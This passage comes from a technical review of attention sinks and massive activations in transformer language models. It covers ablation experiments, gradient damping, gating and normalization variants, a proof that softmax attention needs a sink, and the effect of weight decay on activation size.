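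*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows why a sink's value vector has to be short. Suppose a head puts 99% of its weight on the sink, the other value vectors have a length of at most 1, and the output must be shorter than 0.05. The other tokens can cancel at most 0.01 of the sink's contribution, so the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.06. In principle, a head could also produce almost no output by spreading its attention over value vectors that cancel out. But when the researchers trained a single head to suppress its output on some inputs, it learned to use a sink in every run.

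If a sink only absorbs surplus attention, removing it should send that attention to another sink and leave the output unchanged. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports this for vision-language models. Removing the sinks among the image patches sent their attention back to the sink in the text, and the models' answers hardly changed.

### Massive activations as constants

Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the about 40,000 activations in a layer qualify. They appear in two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is 2,622, and the median is 0.2.

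Massive activations are large at only one or a few tokens, unlike the outlier channels of the previous section, which are large at many. Using Dettmers's definition, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

They then replaced the massive activations in the layer where these first appear.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
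|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their means | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero did no harm. The massive activations are constants that the trained model relies on, like the unit that always equals 1.

Massive activations are useful to the model because, after normalization, they turn the first token into a fixed signal, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. For example, two tokens might have the vectors (1000, 1, −2, 1) and (1000, −1, 2, 3). Normalization divides each by about 500, which gives (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.002) and (2, −0.002, 0.004, 0.006). The differences between the tokens have almost vanished, so every attention head receives nearly the same vector whatever the text begins with and can easily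 learn to give it a high score. One or two early layers write the large values into the residual stream, and layers near the end cancel them by adding their negatives.

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose that the model uses this fixed signal as a bias, a constant added regardless of the input. They split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into contributions from the sinks and from other tokens, and found that the sinks' contribution was nearly the same for every token. This is compatible with heads that do nothing, since zero is also a constant, but it also allows a head to have a nonzero default output.

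They also tried to prevent massive activations by giving each head of a small GPT-2 an extra key and value vector, which the model learned but which belonged to no token. This model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. A third model, which had an extra token at the start of every text, still developed them. Having a place to put surplus attention was therefore not enough to prevent them. This may be because the extra token still had to pass through the layers and become recognisable, whereas the extra key was available to each head from the start.

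### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues think that sinks protect a deep model from blending its tokens together. Suppose a model has no residual stream, and in each layer a token takes half of its new vector from itself and half from an earlier token that never changes. The difference between the two tokens' vectors shrinks by half in each layer, so less than 0.1% remains after ten layers. In a real model, the residual stream slows this blending, and a head that attends to a sink does not add to it.

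They tested the idea in Gemma 7B by changing one word, for example "greatest" to "best", and measuring how far the change spread to other tokens. It spread much further after they removed the marker at the beginning of the text. But the model had learned to rely on the marker, so this ablation can be misleading. Another of their experiments shows that a model can depend on the marker even though the task doesn't require one. A 120-million-parameter model that always saw the marker first during training had a loss of 2.69, which rose to 7.56 without the marker. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink, and its loss was 2.70.

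Their predictions about training are better evidence. More layers and longer texts allow more blending, so both should lead to more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with a strong sink was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Small models trained on only 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many.

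Sun, Canziani and colleagues got a different result with 7-billion-parameter models. Sinks were about as common when the model saw at most 256 tokens as when it saw 4,096. They became much rarer when the loss left out early positions, so that the model learned to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 others before them, even though over-mixing should be worst in those conditions. The researchers suggest that sinks instead help some heads concentrate on nearby words by taking the weight that distant words would otherwise receive. Their models also had more sinks when each head worked with longer vectors, so differences in design may explain part of the disagreement about short texts. The rarity of sinks in models trained only on long contexts is harder to reconcile with over-mixing.

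### Damping the gradients

Normalization helps explain why one coordinate would dominate the vector, but not why it grows so large, because once it dominates, making it ten times larger hardly changes what the next layer receives. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, therefore examined the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients by working back from the loss.

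Attention weights matter in that direction too. The gradient at a token's value vector is

gradient at token s = sum over later tokens t of (weight that t gives to s) × (gradient at t)

Suppose each of 1,000 later tokens has a gradient of 0.01 in the same direction. If each gives the first token 80% of its attention, the first token receives a gradient of 8. A token that gets 0.1% of the attention from each receives a gradient of 0.01. In the models Chen and colleagues measured, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens.

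Normalization reduces this gradient before it reaches the residual stream. Chen and colleagues use the bound

gradient in the stream ≤ (largest learned scale / rms of the token's vector) × gradient after normalization

where rms, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared coordinate. Doubling a vector halves the effect that any small change to it has after normalization, so it also halves the bound. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, a single value of 2,622 is enough to produce an rms of about 41. If the largest learned scale is 1, at most about a fortieth of the gradient gets through.

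The bound shows that a massive activation can damp the gradient, but not that it forms for this reason. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector by r/(r + C), where r is its squared length and C is a learned constant. This shrinks the gradients of short value vectors, such as those at sinks. In a model with 300 million parameters, the typical ratio of the first token's gradient to that of its neighbours fell from 40 to 6. The model's massive activations shrank considerably, but its attention sinks remained.

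This change also shortened the value vectors, so they trained a control that altered only the gradients and left the forward calculation unchanged. The massive activations shrank by a similar amount, which is strong evidence that the gradients at the sink help cause them. Their 1-billion-parameter model with the full modification did about as well on standard tests as the same model without it, and was better at finding one of several facts hidden in a text of 2,048 tokens (71.6% against 65.0%).

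Damping gradients could matter only during training, since a finished model computes none. It also doesn't explain why training would lengthen the first token's vector, because gradient descent updates weights to lower the loss, and small gradients do not themselves lower it. Geometry may explain the lengthening. The output of normalization does not depend on the input vector's length, so the gradient with respect to that vector is at right angles to it, and a step at right angles always makes a vector longer. For example, a step of length 4 from a vector of length 3 gives a vector of length 5. Strong gradients might therefore lengthen the first token's vector until damping weakened them. This is at best an approximation, because training updates weights rather than activations.

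### Having one without the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how many heads put much of their attention on the first token.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
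| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Each coordinate squashed separately instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, set by the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Replacing the normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately nearly eliminated massive activations, yet the model had more sinks than the ordinary one. This function cannot turn one huge value into a fixed signal, so the model, which still used the first token as a sink, must have distinguished that token in some other way. Training only on late positions produced few sinks and activations ten times larger than usual. Each structure can occur without the other, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues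 call their usual co-occurrence largely an architectural artifact.

A gate multiplies a head's output by a learned factor, so a factor close to zero turns the head off. Sinks became rare when the factor depended on the current token's vector, but not when it was fixed. This fits the idea that a head uses a sink to do nothing on some inputs, because a fixed gate can't turn the head on for an apostrophe and off for everything else.

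Some gates reduce both attention sinks and massive activations, while others mainly reduce the activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that a gate after attention reduced both in Pythia-410M, with the largest activation falling from 643 to 157. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found that a gate halved the largest activations in a small model but reduced attention on sinks by only 17%, which was within the variation between seeds. It also cites a published experiment in which a gate on the value vectors cut the largest activation from 1,053 to 125, while the first token still received about 30% of the attention. A gate in that position can suppress a token's contribution, but it cannot switch the head's output on or off for each new token.

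Attention sinks and massive activations are harder to separate in a model that has already been trained. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) changed one coordinate of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the layer that creates the massive activations. This change eliminated the massive activations and reduced the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 89% to about 46%. The sink in that model therefore depended partly on massive activations, although other models form sinks without them.

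### When softmax makes a sink necessary

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that for one kind of task, every accurate softmax model must have a sink. Each sequence in the task begins with a marker and has one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker, and at every other position it must output zero.

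The theorem concerns a single layer of attention with one head and nothing else. Every token carries a label that identifies it as the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token. All except the marker also carry content, which consists of random numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The theorem then says that for any small ε there is an error level η such that

if the model's worst error is at most η, the marker's weight is at least 1 − ε

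at every position except the trigger, for all but an arbitrarily small share of sequences.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that an ordinary position puts 10% of its weight on a token with random content. The output at that position must be zero, and random contents won't reliably cancel, so the value vector would have to leave the content out. But the head uses the same value vector at the trigger, where it needs the content to compute its output. The weight therefore has to go to the marker, which has no such content.

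The result is weaker for models with several layers, where at least one layer must put nearly all its attention weight on the marker at one or more positions other than the trigger. In Ran-Milo's experiments on four-layer models with four heads per layer, some heads had strong sinks and at least one had none.

The result requires the weights to add up to a fixed amount. Ran-Milo also considers attention that replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to one. Such a head can give every token a weight of zero, and he constructs one that solves the task perfectly without a sink. Trained models developed strong sinks under softmax and none under the alternative. The proof also doesn't cover Kaul and colleagues' formula, because its weights can add up to almost zero.

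The result applies to language models only to the extent that their heads resemble the task. The apostrophe head in Gemma resembles it, but words, unlike the task's inputs, are not independent random numbers, and a language model may tolerate a little unwanted output. The theorem also doesn't give massive activations a role, because in this task the marker is already recognisable by its label.

### The life cycle of a massive activation

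McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, followed massive activations through training in their own small models and in the Pythia models. The coordinates where these appeared varied with the seed, and three versions of Pythia-410M had none in common among the three largest at the sink. The largest coordinates emerged early. In one version, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so to the end, while the coordinate in fourth place later collapsed.

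McClendon and colleagues also tested which quantity damps the gradient. In a model with 51 million parameters, they switched off large coordinates one at a time and multiplied the gradient at the sink by the rms of its vector. This product should stay constant if damping depends on the vector's overall size, and it ranged only from 0.89 to 0.95. Removing the largest coordinate changed the rms by 5%, so that coordinate alone accounted for little of the damping in this model.

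The sink is similarly robust. Partway through Pythia-410M's training, removing one leading coordinate lowered attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while removing the top three together lowered it by 0.08, so the leading coordinates are partly redundant. Those three accounted for 55% of the squared length of the sink's vector at that point and 99% by the end of training.

Weight decay largely determines how big the activations get. When McClendon and colleagues continued training the small model from near the peak without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With weight decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate, and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. The massive activation itself levelled off at a constant learning rate instead of falling, so the causal evidence for the decline concerns the general scale of activations more than the largest one. Across different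 settings, the height of the massive activation's peak followed

peak size ∝ 1 / √(weight decay)

so four times as much weight decay halves the peak. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a change in the same direction in their much larger model. Without weight decay, its largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell from 46% to 34% and the perplexity got slightly worse. Very large activations are evidently not a sign of strong sinks or good predictions.

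McClendon and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between the optimizer's steps, which enlarge the weights that write to a coordinate, and weight decay, which shrinks them. In Pythia, the raw gradients on these weights were about a hundredth of the size needed to offset the decay, but Adam's rescaling made them large enough. This balance does not explain the later decline, because with ordinary weight decay those weights kept growing while the activation fell. It also does not explain why some early leaders survive and others collapse.

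They infer from the variation between seeds that suppressing single coordinates may only move the sink to others. That doesn't follow, because the choice of coordinate may be open at the start of training but not later. When they reduced the leading coordinate in their small model, further training rebuilt that same coordinate.

### A defect or a mechanism?

Massive activations are the clearest case so far of a by-product that the trained model comes to rely on. Their coordinates depend on the random seed and their size on weight decay, and models with a different normalization predict text just as well without them. But setting four of them to zero makes a trained LLaMA2-7B collapse. They may have arisen because they damped gradients, which would make them useful from the start. In that case, they helped with a problem that attention sinks had created, and Chen and colleagues solved that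 problem in another way.

It is less clear that attention sinks are by-products. Kaul and colleagues regard them as a symptom of a flaw in the transformer, and engineers have good reasons to remove them. With Kaul and colleagues' modified softmax and optimizer, the perplexity of a model with 350 million parameters rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 when it was stored in four bits, while that of OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size rose from 28.8 to 2,435. But the added 1 and the gates also give the head another way to do nothing, so their success shows that the sink is replaceable without settling whether heads need some way to do nothing.

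Barbero and colleagues argue that because sinks are so widespread and nobody designed them, they must provide something important. Saphra warned about this kind of inference, since nearly all these models share softmax and would share its side effects. Ran-Milo gives a better argument for the same conclusion. If a head sometimes has to contribute nothing, but its attention weights must add up to one, it needs a harmless place to direct that attention. On this view, the task requires the head to be able to switch off, and softmax only determines how it does so. He expects that penalising sinks without changing softmax would either damage this ability or make the model build an equivalent sink elsewhere.

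Training on late positions is the main evidence that models may not need heads to be silent very often. It reduced sinks without adding a gate or changing softmax, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. But it also changed what the model learned to predict, so a more direct test would be to penalise attention to any token with a short value vector, in one model with ordinary softmax and in another with gates. If heads need to be silent, the penalty should raise loss much more in the model without gates.
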